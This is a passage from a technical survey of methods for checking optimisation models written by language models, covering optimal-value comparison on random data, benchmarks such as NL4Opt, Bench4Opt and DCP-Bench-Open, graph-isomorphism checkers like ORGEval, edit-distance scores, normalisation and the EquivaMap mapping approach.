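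A missing constraint changes the optimal value if it matters at the optimum. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on training language models, gives a small example of choosing which sites to open. The correct model has an optimal cost of 590. Without the capacity limits, the cost falls to 565 because site B serves all the demand despite having a capacity of 65. Without the fixed costs of opening a site, it falls to 315. Comparing optimal values catches both faults. The solver's status does not reveal them, because "optimal" only means that the solver found the best solution to the model it received.

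Li and Hai measured how often a fault leaves the optimal value unchanged. They took 326 correct models from the NL4Opt benchmark and made faulty copies, each with one planted error. Of 5,545 faulty models, 1,321 (23.8%) still had the correct optimal value.

| Planted error | Faulty models | Share with the correct optimal value |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint omitted | 846 | 42% |
| Coefficient hard-coded | 755 | 36% |
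| Limit hard-coded | 709 | 34% |
| Two products' coefficients swapped in a constraint | 720 | 33% |
| Term missing from the objective | 647 | 15% |
| Limits of two constraints swapped | 693 | 12% |
| Inequality reversed | 849 | 5% |
| Maximising and minimising confused | 326 | 1% |

Missing constraints are the hardest errors to catch, and language models make them often. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) reports that they account for 37.3% of the errors on NL4Opt and 20.0% of those on MAMO ComplexLP.

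Planted errors may not resemble the ones that language models make, but Li and Hai also examined formulations written by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model. For NL4Opt problems, 562 of its candidates had the correct optimal value. They then tested whether each of these responded sensibly when a number in the problem changed, and 155 failed at least one test. A language model reviewed all 155, and people rechecked part of its work. The review found real faults in 36, such as invented constraints and inequalities that pointed the wrong way. So at least 6.4% of the candidates that passed the execution accuracy check were wrong. The true share may be higher, because the review did not cover the other 407.

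Stored labels also cause errors. Li and Hai found that in 18 of 207 NL4Opt test problems, the benchmark's annotated model and its stored optimal value contradict each other, whether or not the variables must be integers. When the stored value is wrong, execution accuracy rejects correct candidates.

### Many random data sets

The natural repair is to try more data. A program draws a data set at random, fills it into both formulations, solves the two instances and compares their values. It repeats this $n$ times and accepts the candidate only if the values agree every time. One disagreement proves that the optimal values differ on some admissible data, as long as the solver is right. Agreement never proves that they always match, but it becomes more convincing as $n$ grows. If a fault changes the optimal value in a share $r$ of independent draws, then all $n$ draws miss it with probability

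$$(1 - r)^n.$$

The share $r$ depends on how the program samples, as the WORKSHOP pair shows. Let a desk earn $p$ and a bookshelf $q$, with $H$ machine hours and demand for $D$ bookshelves. If $q \le p$, both models recommend only desks, or do equally well with only desks, and their values agree. If $q > p$ and $D < H$, the correct model makes $D$ bookshelves and spends the remaining hours on desks, while the faulty one makes $H$ bookshelves. Their values then differ by

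$$qH - \bigl(qD + p(H - D)\bigr) = (q - p)(H - D).$$

The missing cap therefore shows only when bookshelves earn more than desks and the market cannot absorb a full workshop's output.

A tester might start from the original numbers and vary each profit by up to 10%. A desk then earns between 45 and 55 dollars and a bookshelf between 27 and 33. Because the bookshelf never earns more than the desk, even a million draws would reveal no difference in optimal values. The two ranges overlap only if the variation exceeds 25%. The table gives the results for several sampling rules, all using independent, uniform draws.

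| Sampling rule | Share of draws that expose the missing cap | Chance that five draws all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Each profit within 10% of its original value | 0% | 100% |
| Each profit within 50% of its original value | 13% | 49% |
| Both profits from one common range | 50% | 3% |
| Both profits from one common range; hours and demand from another | 25% | 24% |
| Bookshelf profit always higher, demand always below hours | 100% | 0% |

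Randomising the hours and the demand as well makes the test worse, because in half of the draws demand is at least as large as capacity and the cap has no effect. If a fault shows up only when several conditions hold at once, it shows up less often with each condition that the tester leaves to chance.

The formula also shows that a few agreeing draws rule out only common faults. If a fault shows in 45% of draws, five draws miss it about 5% of the time. Five agreements therefore rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, only faults that show at least that often. A hundred agreements lower the threshold to 3%. These thresholds apply only to the distribution that the program sampled from, which may be very different from a user's data.

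### What happened with five random data sets

Wang and colleagues tried the multi-instance test on Bench4Opt, a benchmark of 394 word problems that keeps each problem's data in a separate file. Four language models (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3 and o1) wrote the candidate formulations, and each comparison used five random data sets. Only 35.62% of the optimisation models were feasible on all five. In 5.89% of the remaining pairs, the optimal values agreed on some data sets but not on others. This rate ranged from 4.42% for GPT-4o's candidates to 7.88% for Claude Opus 4's.

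The low feasibility figure is less surprising given how easily random data can make even a simple model infeasible. If the required quantity and the two suppliers' capacities in the purchasing model from the UNITS pair are drawn independently and uniformly between zero and a common maximum, one draw in six requires more than the suppliers can deliver together. The chance that all five draws are feasible is therefore $(5/6)^5$, or about 40%, even though this model has only one requirement to meet.

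Wang and colleagues present the conflicting verdicts as a weakness of solver-based checking and contrast them with their graph-based check, which gave the same verdict on all five data sets for every model. Consistency shows only that a check's verdict does not depend on which data are drawn, not that the verdict is right. A program that returned "equivalent" for every pair would be perfectly consistent, and so would execution accuracy on the WORKSHOP pair with profits varied by 10%.

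A conflict between draws is useful to a tester who requires agreement every time, because it shows that the formulations have different optimal values on at least one data set. A single draw could have missed this difference. The 5.89% is better read as the share of pairs for which one data set was not enough. It leaves out some such pairs, because rare faults seldom produce a conflict. If a fault shows in a fraction $r$ of all draws, five draws give mixed verdicts with probability $1 - r^5 - (1-r)^5$, which is 94% for $r = 0.5$ but only 5% for $r = 0.01$.

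### Choosing data that expose faults

A tester who has the reference can do much better than choosing data at random. The first aim is for every constraint to affect the optimal value in at least one data set. To check this, the tester can delete each constraint from the reference in turn, solve again and see whether the optimal value changes. If it does, the data set would expose a candidate that omits that constraint; otherwise, the tester needs other data for it. In the workshop example, deleting the cap on bookshelves leaves the optimal value unchanged with the original numbers but changes it once the two profits are swapped. Candidates sometimes contain constraints that the reference lacks, so it makes sense to repeat the procedure on the candidate's constraints. Li and Hai prove that this extra work is unavoidable for tests like theirs, which observe only the solver's results, because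 an added constraint that is slack on all the tested data leaves every result unchanged.

The second aim is to keep most of the data feasible. The simplest method is to choose a plan first, then set limits that allow it. For a constraint $a^\top x \le b$ and a plan $x_0$, setting $b = a^\top x_0 + s$ with $s \ge 0$ guarantees that $x_0$ satisfies the constraint. In the purchasing model, the tester might pick 60 units from one supplier and 40 from the other, then set the capacities at or above those amounts and the requirement at or below 100. A small $s$ makes the constraint tight or nearly tight at $x_0$, but the optimal plan may lie elsewhere, so the deletion test is still necessary.

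A few deliberately infeasible data sets are also worth including. If the company needs 131 units and its suppliers can deliver 60 and 70, the correct model has no solution, while a candidate that lacks either capacity limit still returns a plan. Li and Hai set a capacity to zero or a requirement to a very large number, but only where this is known to make the reference model infeasible. That was the case for 270 of the 846 constraints they omitted, and their tests detected all 270 omissions.

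Such extremes are much less reliable without a reference. ReLoop, a 2026 system by Lian and colleagues, multiplies a capacity by 0.001 and flags a possible missing constraint if the optimal value changes by less than 5%. When Li and Hai reimplemented the rule, it flagged 54.9% of their correct models. It would also flag the correct workshop model, because cutting the demand for bookshelves from 70 to 0.07 leaves the optimal value at 5000.

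The third aim is to include extreme sizes. The travelling-salesman constraint that Robbins and colleagues examined fails only with three cities. A tester who draws the number of cities uniformly between 3 and 50 has a 1 in 48 chance of exposing the fault on each draw, so five draws miss it 90% of the time. Deliberately testing the smallest admissible sizes adds almost no work. Tests should also include large numbers, because they expose faults such as a whole number written with too few digits.

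### Benchmarks that hold back some of the data

Comparing optimal values on many data sets requires a candidate that can accept new data. In NL4Opt and similar benchmarks, the problem text contains all the numbers, and a language model may write them straight into the code. Someone who then wants to change the workshop's hours has to work out which 100 in the program represents them. Li and Hai avoid this by using a language model twice, first to list the quantities in the text and then to write a formulation that refers to them only by name.

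Other benchmarks separate the data from the start. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) lists three benchmarks for such abstract modelling: ComplexOR (37 problems), NLP4LP (269) and OptiBench (816). *ProOPF* (2026) covers power systems, where the task is to choose generator outputs that the grid can carry. In 56 of its 121 test cases, the language model sees a description without concrete parameters. The evaluator runs the generated code on parameters supplied separately and compares the optimal value with the expert's. This detects code that cannot take new data, but it can miss the omission of a constraint that doesn't bind at those parameters.

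*DCP-Bench-Open* (Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns, 2025) tests each candidate on several hidden data sets. Its 164 problems come from constraint programming, a relative of integer programming that also allows logical conditions such as "all these values differ". It includes a total of 167 data sets for 23 of the problems. The language model sees one data set per problem as an example and has to write a formulation that also works on the others.

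The three scores are accuracy on the visible data set, accuracy averaged over all data sets, and a strict score that counts a problem as solved only if the candidate succeeds on every data set. GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 did best, each solving 18 of 23 problems (78.3%) on the visible data set and 14 (60.9%) under the strict score. gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder each fell from 16 to 11. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the smallest drop, 8.7 percentage points.

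For these four language models, which vary in strength, between a fifth and a third of the candidates that passed the single-instance test failed on other data. The percentages are rough because there were only 23 problems, but the gap is too large to ignore. Michailidis and colleagues suspect that the language models copied features of the example into the optimisation model, such as a fixed array size or an assumed range of values. Slow code might account for some of the failures, but in a later experiment with a 30-minute limit, most failures on hidden data in the two Python-based modelling systems were wrong answers or models with no solution.

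### When the solver returns no clean answer

Comparing two optimal values requires both solves to end with a proven optimum. If the reference has an optimum and the candidate is infeasible or unbounded, the two models differ and the tester can reject the candidate. For example, dropping the limit on machine hours from the workshop model makes desk production and profit unlimited, so the solver returns an unbounded status. If both models are infeasible, the tester learns that neither allows a plan on these data but learns nothing about the objectives. Wang and colleagues call solver-based evaluation uninformative in this case.

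Benchmarks can further blur the distinction between infeasible and unbounded models. Li and Hai treat the label "No Best Solution" as matched if the candidate is either one. A reference that allows no plan is then counted as matching a candidate that allows unlimited profit. A careful comparison would record the two statuses separately.

Time limits are harder to handle because a correct but slow candidate, such as GPT-5.5's model of the shared labour pool, can fail. Michailidis and colleagues chose hidden data sets that their reference solves in under 5 seconds, and in most experiments they gave each candidate 10 seconds.

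When a solver runs out of time on a minimisation MILP, it usually has a best plan so far and a proven lower bound. Suppose it stops on the reference with a plan that costs 1000 and a proof that no plan costs less than 970, so the optimal value lies between 970 and 1000. If the candidate's range is 1005 to 1020, the two optimal values must differ. If the range is 990 to 1010, they may or may not differ, and the right verdict is "not decided". Comparing the two best plans as if they were optima could wrongly accept or wrongly reject the candidate. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of large problems, uses the proven optimum as its reference value where the solver Gurobi finds one in time, and the best feasible value otherwise. A best feasible value is a fair basis for judging how good a program's solution is, but it cannot show that two formulations agree.

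Even when a solver finishes, the optimal value it reports is approximate. If it stops once it is within 0.01% of the optimum, two runs on a problem with a cost of one million can differ by 100. The absolute tolerance of $10^{-6}$ that Zhou and colleagues use might then reject a model that differs from the reference only in the order of its lines. A relative tolerance of 0.01% would accept that difference, but at this scale it would also miss an omitted cost of 99. The solver's stopping rule should be much tighter than the tolerance of the comparison.

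### Allowing for a change of units

Using random data does not by itself stop the check from rejecting the UNITS pair, since the two values differ on every draw with a positive cost. One of several partial remedies is to compare the ratio of the two values across data sets. The value in cents is always 100 times the value in dollars, so a constant positive ratio suggests a harmless change of units. This test needs more than one data set, because any two positive numbers have some ratio. It can then distinguish a full conversion to cents from one that converts only one of the two costs. A candidate that minimises $400x + 6y$, for example, buys as much as it can from the wrong supplier, and its value is about 26 times the reference's when the company needs 100 units but 1.5 times when it needs 50.

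The ratio test still rejects some sound models. A candidate that minimises cost per required unit has the same optimal decisions as one that minimises total cost, but the ratio between their optimal values changes with the requirement. A candidate that turns "maximise profit" into "minimise negative profit" reverses the sign of the optimal value, so the tester has to convert both models to the same direction before comparing them.

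A better remedy is to compare the plans. Michailidis and colleagues tell the language model which quantities to print, then insert the printed solution into the reference model. They accept the solution if it satisfies every constraint there and reaches the optimal value under the reference objective. The candidate's units for the objective no longer matter. In the UNITS pair, both models can print 60 and 40, which cost 480 dollars in the reference. The check is also stricter about constraints. With the workshop's profits swapped, the faulty model prints 100 bookshelves, and the check rejects that plan because it breaks the reference model's cap.

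This remedy depends on a reference model that accepts every correct plan. Some of the benchmark's earlier reference models contained symmetry-breaking constraints, which reject a correct plan if it lists two identical vans in the other order. Michailidis and colleagues had to find and correct such models by hand. The printed quantities must also mean the same thing in both models, so the problem statement has to specify in advance what a candidate model must print.

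Li and Hai avoid the units problem differently, by comparing the candidate only with itself on changed data. For example, more capacity should never lead to a worse plan, whatever the currency. They prove that multiplying the whole objective by a positive number cannot affect their tests. Their tests flagged none of the 326 correct models. But without a reference structure, the tests also caught none of the 846 omitted constraints, because a constraint missing from the candidate leaves nothing to test.

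### The cost of solving

Repeated solving takes negligible time on textbook problems. Li and Hai's tests needed about 25 solves per model, which took 0.014 seconds in total on one processor core. Industrial MILPs can take much longer. Wang and colleagues sampled 75 instances from MIPLIB, a public library of MILPs, with 25 in each of three classes. Solver-based evaluation took about an hour on average for the "easy" instances and longer for the "hard" ones. The "open" instances have no known optimal value to compare.

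Five data sets require ten solves for each pair of models, or about ten hours if each solve takes an hour. Storing the reference's optimal values halves the solving time for later candidates, but reinforcement learning may need verdicts on thousands of attempts. Testers can save most of this time by using small instances, which often expose faults, as with the three cities. Small instances can also contain very large numbers with little extra solving time. However, they cannot expose a fault that appears only when there are many cities, products or periods.

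## Matching two models as graphs

Comparing the optimal values of two models can overlook a missing constraint if it doesn't change the optimal value for the data used. A structural check compares the models themselves without solving them, so it detects the missing constraint whatever the data. However, it also flags harmless differences in how the same model is written.

### Counting matching declarations

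The earliest structural check is *canonical accuracy*, which Wang and colleagues trace to Ramamonjison, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Operations Research with Auto-Formulation of Optimization Models From Problem Descriptions*. The contest behind the NL4Opt benchmark, described by Ramamonjison, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NL4Opt Competition*, used it to score entries. A program turns each declaration (the objective or one constraint) into a list of coefficients and looks for the same list in the reference. For problem $i$, let $D_i$ be the number of declarations in the reference, and let $U_i$ be the number of declarations in either model that have no match in the other. The problem then costs $e_i = \min(U_i, D_i)$ points, and the score over $N$ problems is

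$$1 - \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_N}{D_1 + D_2 + \dots + D_N}.$$

The minimum caps the penalty for a very bad candidate at one whole problem. A constraint with a wrong coefficient leaves one unmatched declaration on each side, so it is penalised twice as much as an omitted constraint.

The workshop model has three declarations: the objective, the limit on machine hours and the cap on bookshelves. A candidate that omits the cap leaves one declaration unmatched and scores 2/3. A correct candidate that lists bookshelves before desks scores 0, because its objective is written as (30, 50) instead of (50, 30) and its cap as (1, 0) instead of (0, 1). That leaves two unmatched declarations on each side, four in all, and the formula counts at most three.

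The competition avoided this problem by telling entrants which order to use for the variables. The organisers' baseline scored 0.610 and the winning team scored 0.899. The organisers later tested ChatGPT, which scored 0.927, but they had experts judge each of its declarations by hand. An expert can recognise a correct constraint even when its variables are in an unfamiliar order, so this score is not strictly comparable with the others.

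### A graph that ignores order

Representing each model as a graph makes the comparison independent of the order in which variables and constraints are listed. ORGEval, the checker built by Wang and colleagues, creates a node for each variable and each constraint, and draws an edge wherever a variable appears in a constraint. The graph is bipartite, meaning that edges only join variable nodes to constraint nodes. ORGEval labels each variable node with the variable's objective coefficient and type (continuous or whole-number), each constraint node with the constraint's right-hand side and direction ($\le$, $\ge$ or $=$), and each edge with the variable's coefficient in that constraint.

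The workshop's graph has two variable nodes, labelled 50 and 30, and two constraint nodes, labelled "$\le 100$" and "$\le 70$". Three edges, each with weight 1, join the hours constraint to both products and the cap to bookshelves. The graph does not depend on the names of the variables or the order of the lines. Two instances are the same up to reordering exactly when their graphs are isomorphic, meaning that some pairing of their nodes preserves every label and every edge.

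The fast test for isomorphism is colour refinement, also known as the Weisfeiler–Lehman test after its inventors. Each node starts with a colour that encodes its label. In every round, each node takes a new colour computed from its old one and those of its neighbours. If $C_t(v)$ is the colour of node $v$ after $t$ rounds and $A_{vw}$ is the weight of the edge between $v$ and $w$, the rule is

$$C_{t+1}(v) = \text{hash}\Bigl(C_t(v),\; \sum_{w} A_{vw}\, h\bigl(C_t(w)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

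where the functions $\text{hash}$ and $h$ give different codes to different inputs. The rounds stop when no colour class splits any further. If one model then has, say, three nodes of some colour and the other has two, the graphs cannot be isomorphic.

In the workshop every node has its own colour from the start, so a better illustration is a model with many identical numbers. Suppose a festival wants to book as many of four bands as possible, but bands 1 and 2 refuse to share a bill, as do 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. With $x_i = 1$ if band $i$ plays, the model is

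$$\max\; x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_1 + x_2 \le 1,\;\; x_2 + x_3 \le 1,\;\; x_3 + x_4 \le 1,\;\; x_i \in \{0, 1\}.$$

| Round | Colour classes of the variables | Colour classes of the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Start | all four together | all three together |
| 1 | $\{x_1, x_4\}$, in one constraint each; $\{x_2, x_3\}$, in two each | all three together |
| 2 | as before | the first and third, with one variable of each colour; the second, with two of the same colour |
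| 3 | as before | as before |

Information spreads by one edge per round. The constraints cannot split in round 1 because all the variables still look the same. Nothing changes after round 3, and the remaining ties reflect a real symmetry, because reversing the list of bands gives the same model.

### Two models with the same colours

Colour refinement can prove that two models differ, but equal colours do not prove that they are the same. One example has six bands, each of which refuses to share a bill with exactly two of the others. In the first model, the refusals form two triangles (1, 2 and 3 all refuse each other, as do 4, 5 and 6). In the second, they form a single ring, in which each band refuses its two neighbours. Both models maximise $x_1 + \dots + x_6$ subject to $x_i + x_j \le 1$ for each pair that refuses to share a bill.

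Every variable in either model appears in two constraints, and every constraint contains two variables. No round separates the variables from each other or the constraints from each other, so both models end with six variables of one colour and six constraints of another. But the festival can book at most two bands in the triangle model, one from each triangle, and three in the ring model, by taking every other band.

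If the variables could take fractional values, both optima would be 3, with every variable at one half. Two LPs with the same colours always have the same optimal value. The proof takes an optimal plan of the first LP and replaces each variable by the average over all variables of its colour. The objective value stays the same, because variables of one colour share an objective coefficient. The averaged plan is also feasible, because constraints of one colour reduce to the same condition on it, and that condition is an average of constraints that the original plan satisfied. The second LP has the same colours and reduces to the same conditions, so the averaged plan works there too. The argument fails for whole-number variables because the average of 0 and 1 is not a whole number.

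Researchers found the same limit in graph neural networks trained to predict properties of MILPs. These networks pass information between neighbouring nodes much as colour refinement does. *On Representing Mixed-Integer Linear Programs by Graph Neural Networks* (2022) shows that they cannot tell some MILPs apart if the final colouring contains ties, and it calls MILPs with such ties foldable. For unfoldable MILPs, where refinement gives each node its own colour, it proves that the networks can approximate the relevant properties to any accuracy. Ties are rare if the data are arbitrary real numbers. *Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks for (Mixed-Integer) Quadratic Programs* (2024) proves that a generic instance with a quadratic objective and linear constraints is unfoldable. Ties are more likely in practical models, which have many coefficients equal to 1 and many identical lorries,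 machines and bins.

### When equal colours are enough

Wang and colleagues identify a class of graphs with ties for which equal colours do prove isomorphism. They call an instance *symmetric decomposable* if, once the nodes with a colour of their own are set aside, the rest fall into $k$ groups of equal size such that:

- all nodes within a group have different colours;
- every group contains the same set of colours;
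- no edge runs between two groups.

The four-band model qualifies. Only the middle constraint, $x_2 + x_3 \le 1$, has a colour of its own. Without it, the graph splits into two groups, one containing $x_1$, $x_2$ and their shared constraint, and the other containing $x_4$, $x_3$ and theirs. The triangles and the ring do not qualify. Each has six variables of one colour and six constraints of another, so it would have to split into six groups, each with one variable and one constraint. But every variable has edges to two constraints, so edges would run between the groups.

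The theorem states that two symmetric decomposable instances are the same up to reordering exactly when refinement gives them the same colours in the same numbers. The proof builds the reordering by first pairing the nodes with unique colours, then pairing the two models' groups in any order, and finally pairing the nodes within each group by colour. A node's neighbours are all either in its own group or uniquely coloured, so its colour determines the weights of all its edges, and the pairing preserves those weights.

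ORGEval uses the theorem as follows:

1. Fill the same data into the reference and the candidate, build both graphs and refine their colours.
2. Reject the candidate if the two collections of colours differ.
3. If they agree, test whether the candidate is symmetric decomposable. Accept it if so and reject it otherwise.

To run this test, the program first checks that all the shared colours occur equally often. It then collects a group of nodes by following edges from one node, and reports failure if a colour appears twice in a group or an edge connects two groups.

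Rejecting in step 3 is correct only if the reference itself is symmetric decomposable, because any reordering of it would then also be symmetric decomposable. If the two triangles were the reference, the procedure would reject an exact copy. Anyone who applies the procedure to their own reference should therefore test the reference first and return "not decided" if it fails.

Bin packing, where items of given sizes must go into as few identical bins as possible, illustrates the benefit of the wider class. Identical bins always produce ties, so the instance is foldable. With three bins and two items of different sizes, however, each bin forms a group of four nodes: a variable for whether the bin is in use, two variables that assign the items to it, and its capacity constraint. The two constraints that place the items each have a unique colour. If the items have the same size, this grouping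 fails because the two item constraints share a colour, which occurs twice, while the colour of the bins' capacity constraints occurs three times.

Random data usually avoid such accidental ties. Wang and colleagues prove that an instance is symmetric decomposable with probability 1 if every variable has at least one coefficient drawn independently from a continuous distribution. This condition is restrictive and does not cover bin packing, because an item's size appears in the columns of all the bins. A bin packing instance is still symmetric decomposable if the random sizes differ.

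Random data also help to check whether the formulations match in general, rather than only on one instance. If a candidate hard-codes 100 available hours, it matches the reference on the original data but fails on almost any new data. Comparing the graphs reveals this error even when the hours don't limit the best plan, a case that comparing optimal values would miss.

### Speed, and the scores on Bench4Opt

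Refinement takes at most about as many rounds as the graph has nodes. For $m$ variables and $n$ constraints, Wang and colleagues bound the total cost by $O(k(m+n)^2)$, where $k$ is the number of groups, so the time depends on the model's size and not on how hard it is to solve. They timed the check on the same 75 MIPLIB instances they used to time the solvers. It took an average of 0.21 seconds on the easy instances (which average 1,848 variables and constraints), 3.83 seconds on the hard ones (10,463) and 32.07 seconds on the open ones (17,050). These figures measure only speed. A MIPLIB instance may not be symmetric decomposable, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee.

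Bench4Opt, the benchmark built for this check, covers standard problem types such as diets, staff scheduling, knapsacks and vehicle routing. According to Zhu and Xu, its 394 entries are 197 problems, each worded in two ways. All the reference models passed the test for symmetric decomposability. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 did best, each with 54.82% of its candidates accepted.

The ICML 2026 version of this work, *Certified Evaluation for LLMs in Optimization Modeling*, reports the same top score. It changes the relation's name to "formulation isomorphism", which describes more precisely what the program tests, and limits the claim of provable correctness to instances certified as symmetric decomposable.

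Some of the rejected 45% may be correct models in a different form. DeepSeek-V3 scored 63.45% on the structured wording, which lists the decision variables and constraints, and 46.19% on the unstructured wording, which only describes the situation. The unstructured wording is harder to understand, but it also lets the language model choose its own variables, and any choice that differs from the reference's counts as wrong. Reasoning models such as o1 (47.21%) scored lower than ordinary ones, possibly for the same reason. Wang and colleagues suggest that mistakes accumulate over a long chain of reasoning, but a language model that thinks for longer might also reformulate the problem more. Acceptance rates alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

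### The two test pairs, and a swap of names

ORGEval correctly classifies the WORKSHOP pair as not equivalent. Only the reference has a node for the cap on bookshelves, so the colours differ on every data set, including those where the cap has no effect on the optimal plan.

Graph matching gets the UNITS pair wrong. It rejects a harmless change from dollars to cents because the variable nodes have the labels 4 and 6 in one model and 400 and 600 in the other.

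Ignoring names can also cause a false acceptance. Suppose a language model confuses the two products throughout, so that desks earn 30 dollars, bookshelves earn 50, and the cap of 70 applies to desks:

$$\max\; 30\,\text{desks} + 50\,\text{bookshelves} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{desks} + \text{bookshelves} \le 100,\;\; \text{desks} \le 70.$$

This graph is isomorphic to the reference's, with each product matched to the other. The candidate recommends 100 bookshelves, although the market will absorb only 70. If the code makes the same swap with symbolic data, neither random draws nor comparing optimal values will expose it. Finding the mistake requires knowing what the variables mean, as with the plant that is open in one model and closed in the other.

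### Counting the differences

An isomorphism test gives a yes or a no. In 2024 Xing and colleagues proposed a score based on graph edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one graph into another. A change adds, removes or relabels a node or an edge. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* describes the result as a continuous score between 0 and 1. The distance is zero only when the graphs are isomorphic, so computing it exactly also distinguishes the two triangles from the ring. But exact computation is NP-hard in general, which limits it to small models.

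A partial score is useful in training, where it can reward a candidate that is nearly right, and the list of edits shows where the two models differ. But the score is a poor measure of correctness, because a correct model can be further from the reference than a wrong one. If every change counts as one edit, the wrong model in the WORKSHOP pair is two edits from the reference, because the cap's node and its single edge are missing. The UNITS pair is also two edits apart, because two labels differ. Adding a slack variable to the limit on machine hours leaves a model correct but takes three edits: a new node, a new edge and a change from $\le$ to $=$.

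Klamkin, Deza and colleagues (2025), in *DualSchool*, ran into this problem when they tested whether language models can write the dual of an LP, a standard exercise in introductory courses. A program produces the reference dual, but an LP has several correct duals because textbooks differ in their conventions. Plain edit distance rejected many of them. Comparing optimal values accepts wrong answers. An LP and its dual have the same optimal value, so a language model that repeats the original LP always passes. The researchers also considered comparing the feasible sets as geometric shapes, but decided against it because a test for congruent shapes would accept a set that had been rotated or shifted, which breaks the link between the dual and the original.

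Their solution, *canonical graph edit distance*, rewrites both models in a standard form before it counts edits:

- It turns maximisation into minimisation and $\ge$ into $\le$.
- It removes slack variables and restores the inequalities.
- If a variable has only an upper limit, it reverses the variable's sign throughout the model, so that the limit becomes a lower one.
- It splits a variable that can take either sign, or that has limits on both sides, into $x^+ - x^-$. If one author wrote $-x$ where the other wrote $x$, the two halves merely change places, and the graph comparison ignores order anyway.

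The test set contains over 1,300 LPs, none with more than nine variables in the source models, so the time needed to compute edit distance hardly matters. Leading open language models produced wrong duals even for the smallest LPs, which have two variables. The standard form does not account for changes of scale or substitutions of variables, so the UNITS pair would still be treated as two different models. Klamkin and colleagues intend this, because they designed the method for duals and advise others to decide which differences to ignore.

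### How often a matcher rejects equal feasible sets

Zhu and Xu provide the best evidence on how often this strictness matters. They proved that the feasible sets were equal for 108 candidates from GPT-5.4, 41 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 84 from Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. An ORGEval-style matcher rejected 25, 8 and 18 of these, or 22% overall.

They used their own implementation of the matcher and do not claim that it behaves exactly like the official one. Their count is based only on feasible sets, so some of the 51 candidates may have had a wrong objective and deserved rejection, and 22% is therefore not a false-rejection rate. The count also leaves out a large source of false rejections. A matcher always rejects rewritings that add slack or auxiliary variables, but none of the 51 pairs involves an extra variable, because the evaluator reached no decision on any candidate that it would have had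 to project onto the reference's variables.

In one case, a model written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with five yes/no variables and 18 inequalities, the evidence goes beyond feasible sets. The proofs established that the model had the same feasible set, optimal value and optimal plans as the reference, and ranked all plans the same way. The matcher still rejected it, but accepted Sonnet's answer to the other wording of the same problem. This is a false rejection if the purpose is to check whether the candidate encodes the right problem. Wang and colleagues could defend the rejection because they want a check that also detects differences in a formulation's strength, and the relaxations of the two models have different optimal values.

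### Normalising the models first

A program can remove many harmless differences before it builds the graphs, as canonical graph edit distance does for duals. The table shows what a program would have to do to remove the differences caused by the common rewritings.

| Rewriting | Plain matching | Normalisation that would remove the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming and reordering | accepts | none needed |
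| Objective in cents | rejects | divide the objective by its largest coefficient |
| Constraint multiplied by a positive constant | rejects | divide each constraint by its largest coefficient |
| Slack variable | rejects | drop the slack and restore the inequality |
| Objective moved into a constraint | rejects | substitute the definition back |
| Split variable | rejects | merge two columns that are negatives of each other |
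| Constraint already implied by the others | rejects | solve one LP per constraint and delete those that are implied |
| Valid inequality that tightens the relaxation | rejects | requires reasoning about whole numbers |
| Symmetry-breaking constraint | rejects | none, since the feasible sets differ |
| Auxiliary variable for a product | rejects | requires a rule for that particular construction |

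Scaling takes little computation and should probably be standard. With it, the matcher accepts the UNITS pair and still rejects a candidate that converts only one of the two prices to cents. The verdict is weaker, though, because acceptance then guarantees the same ranking of plans but not the same optimal value. The program should use exact fractions, because in ordinary computer arithmetic $0.1 + 0.2$ differs slightly from $0.3$ and the two would get different colours. A change in a variable's own units, such as kilograms to tonnes, is harder to undo. It alters one coefficient in every constraint where the variable appears, so the scales of the columns and constraints must be determined together.

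Removing implied constraints is more powerful. If an LP's feasible set has an interior, which rules out equations, there is only one way to write that set without implied constraints, apart from the order and scale of the constraints. Two such LPs with the same feasible set therefore differ only in order after normalisation, so a graph matcher can recognise them. This requires solving one LP per constraint, which gives up some of the speed advantage but is still far faster than solving a hard MILP.

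Normalisation also makes the verdict depend on the data again. With 100 machine hours, the cap of 70 bookshelves limits production, and the matcher still rejects the WORKSHOP pair. With 60 hours, there is not enough time to make 70 bookshelves, so the program deletes the cap from the reference and accepts the faulty candidate. If hours and demand are drawn independently from the same range, this happens in half of all draws, and the probability that five draws all miss the fault is about 3%. Comparing optimal values misses it with a probability of 24% when the two profits also come from a common range, while plain matching always detects the missing cap. A tester can keep both advantages by running the plain matcher first and treating a match that appears only after normalisation as valid only for the data at hand.

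Normalisation can make only some equivalent MILPs match. Scaling the constraints, dropping slacks and deleting constraints that the relaxation implies leave the optimal value of the relaxation unchanged. Sonnet's rejected model and its reference have relaxations with different optimal values, so they would still have different colours after these steps. Only an argument that uses the whole-number requirement can show that their feasible sets are the same.

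## Finding a mapping between variables and testing it on a solved instance

Two formulations may be easy to compare even if no graph matcher could align them, because a short calculation often turns a solution to one into a solution to the other. EquivaMap, which Zhai and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, uses a language model to propose that calculation and a program to test it on one solved instance. This approach accepts many rewritings that graph matching rejects, but its result depends on a single solution.

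### From a proposed map to a verdict

EquivaMap takes a reference and a candidate with their data filled in and proceeds as follows:

1. A prompt gives the language model a description in words of each variable, along with the variable's role in the constraints and the objective.
2. The language model writes each reference variable as a sum of candidate variables, each multiplied by a fixed number. Together these sums form a linear map.
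3. A solver finds an optimal plan for the candidate.
4. The program applies the map to this plan, which gives a value for every reference variable.
5. The program checks whether the translated plan satisfies all the reference's constraints and reaches the reference's optimal value under the reference's objective.
6. The program makes $K = 3$ attempts and accepts the candidate if any of them succeeds.

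If the reference minimises $c^\top x$ subject to $Ax \le b$ and has optimal value $v_R$, the map is a matrix $T$. With $y^*$ for the candidate's optimal plan, the conditions in step 5 are

$$A\,T y^* \le b \quad\text{and}\quad c^\top T y^* = v_R,$$

and any reference variable that must be a whole number has to come out as one. The language model only proposes the map, and arithmetic decides whether it passes. Someone has to solve the reference once to get $v_R$, but checking a map after that takes no further solver calls.

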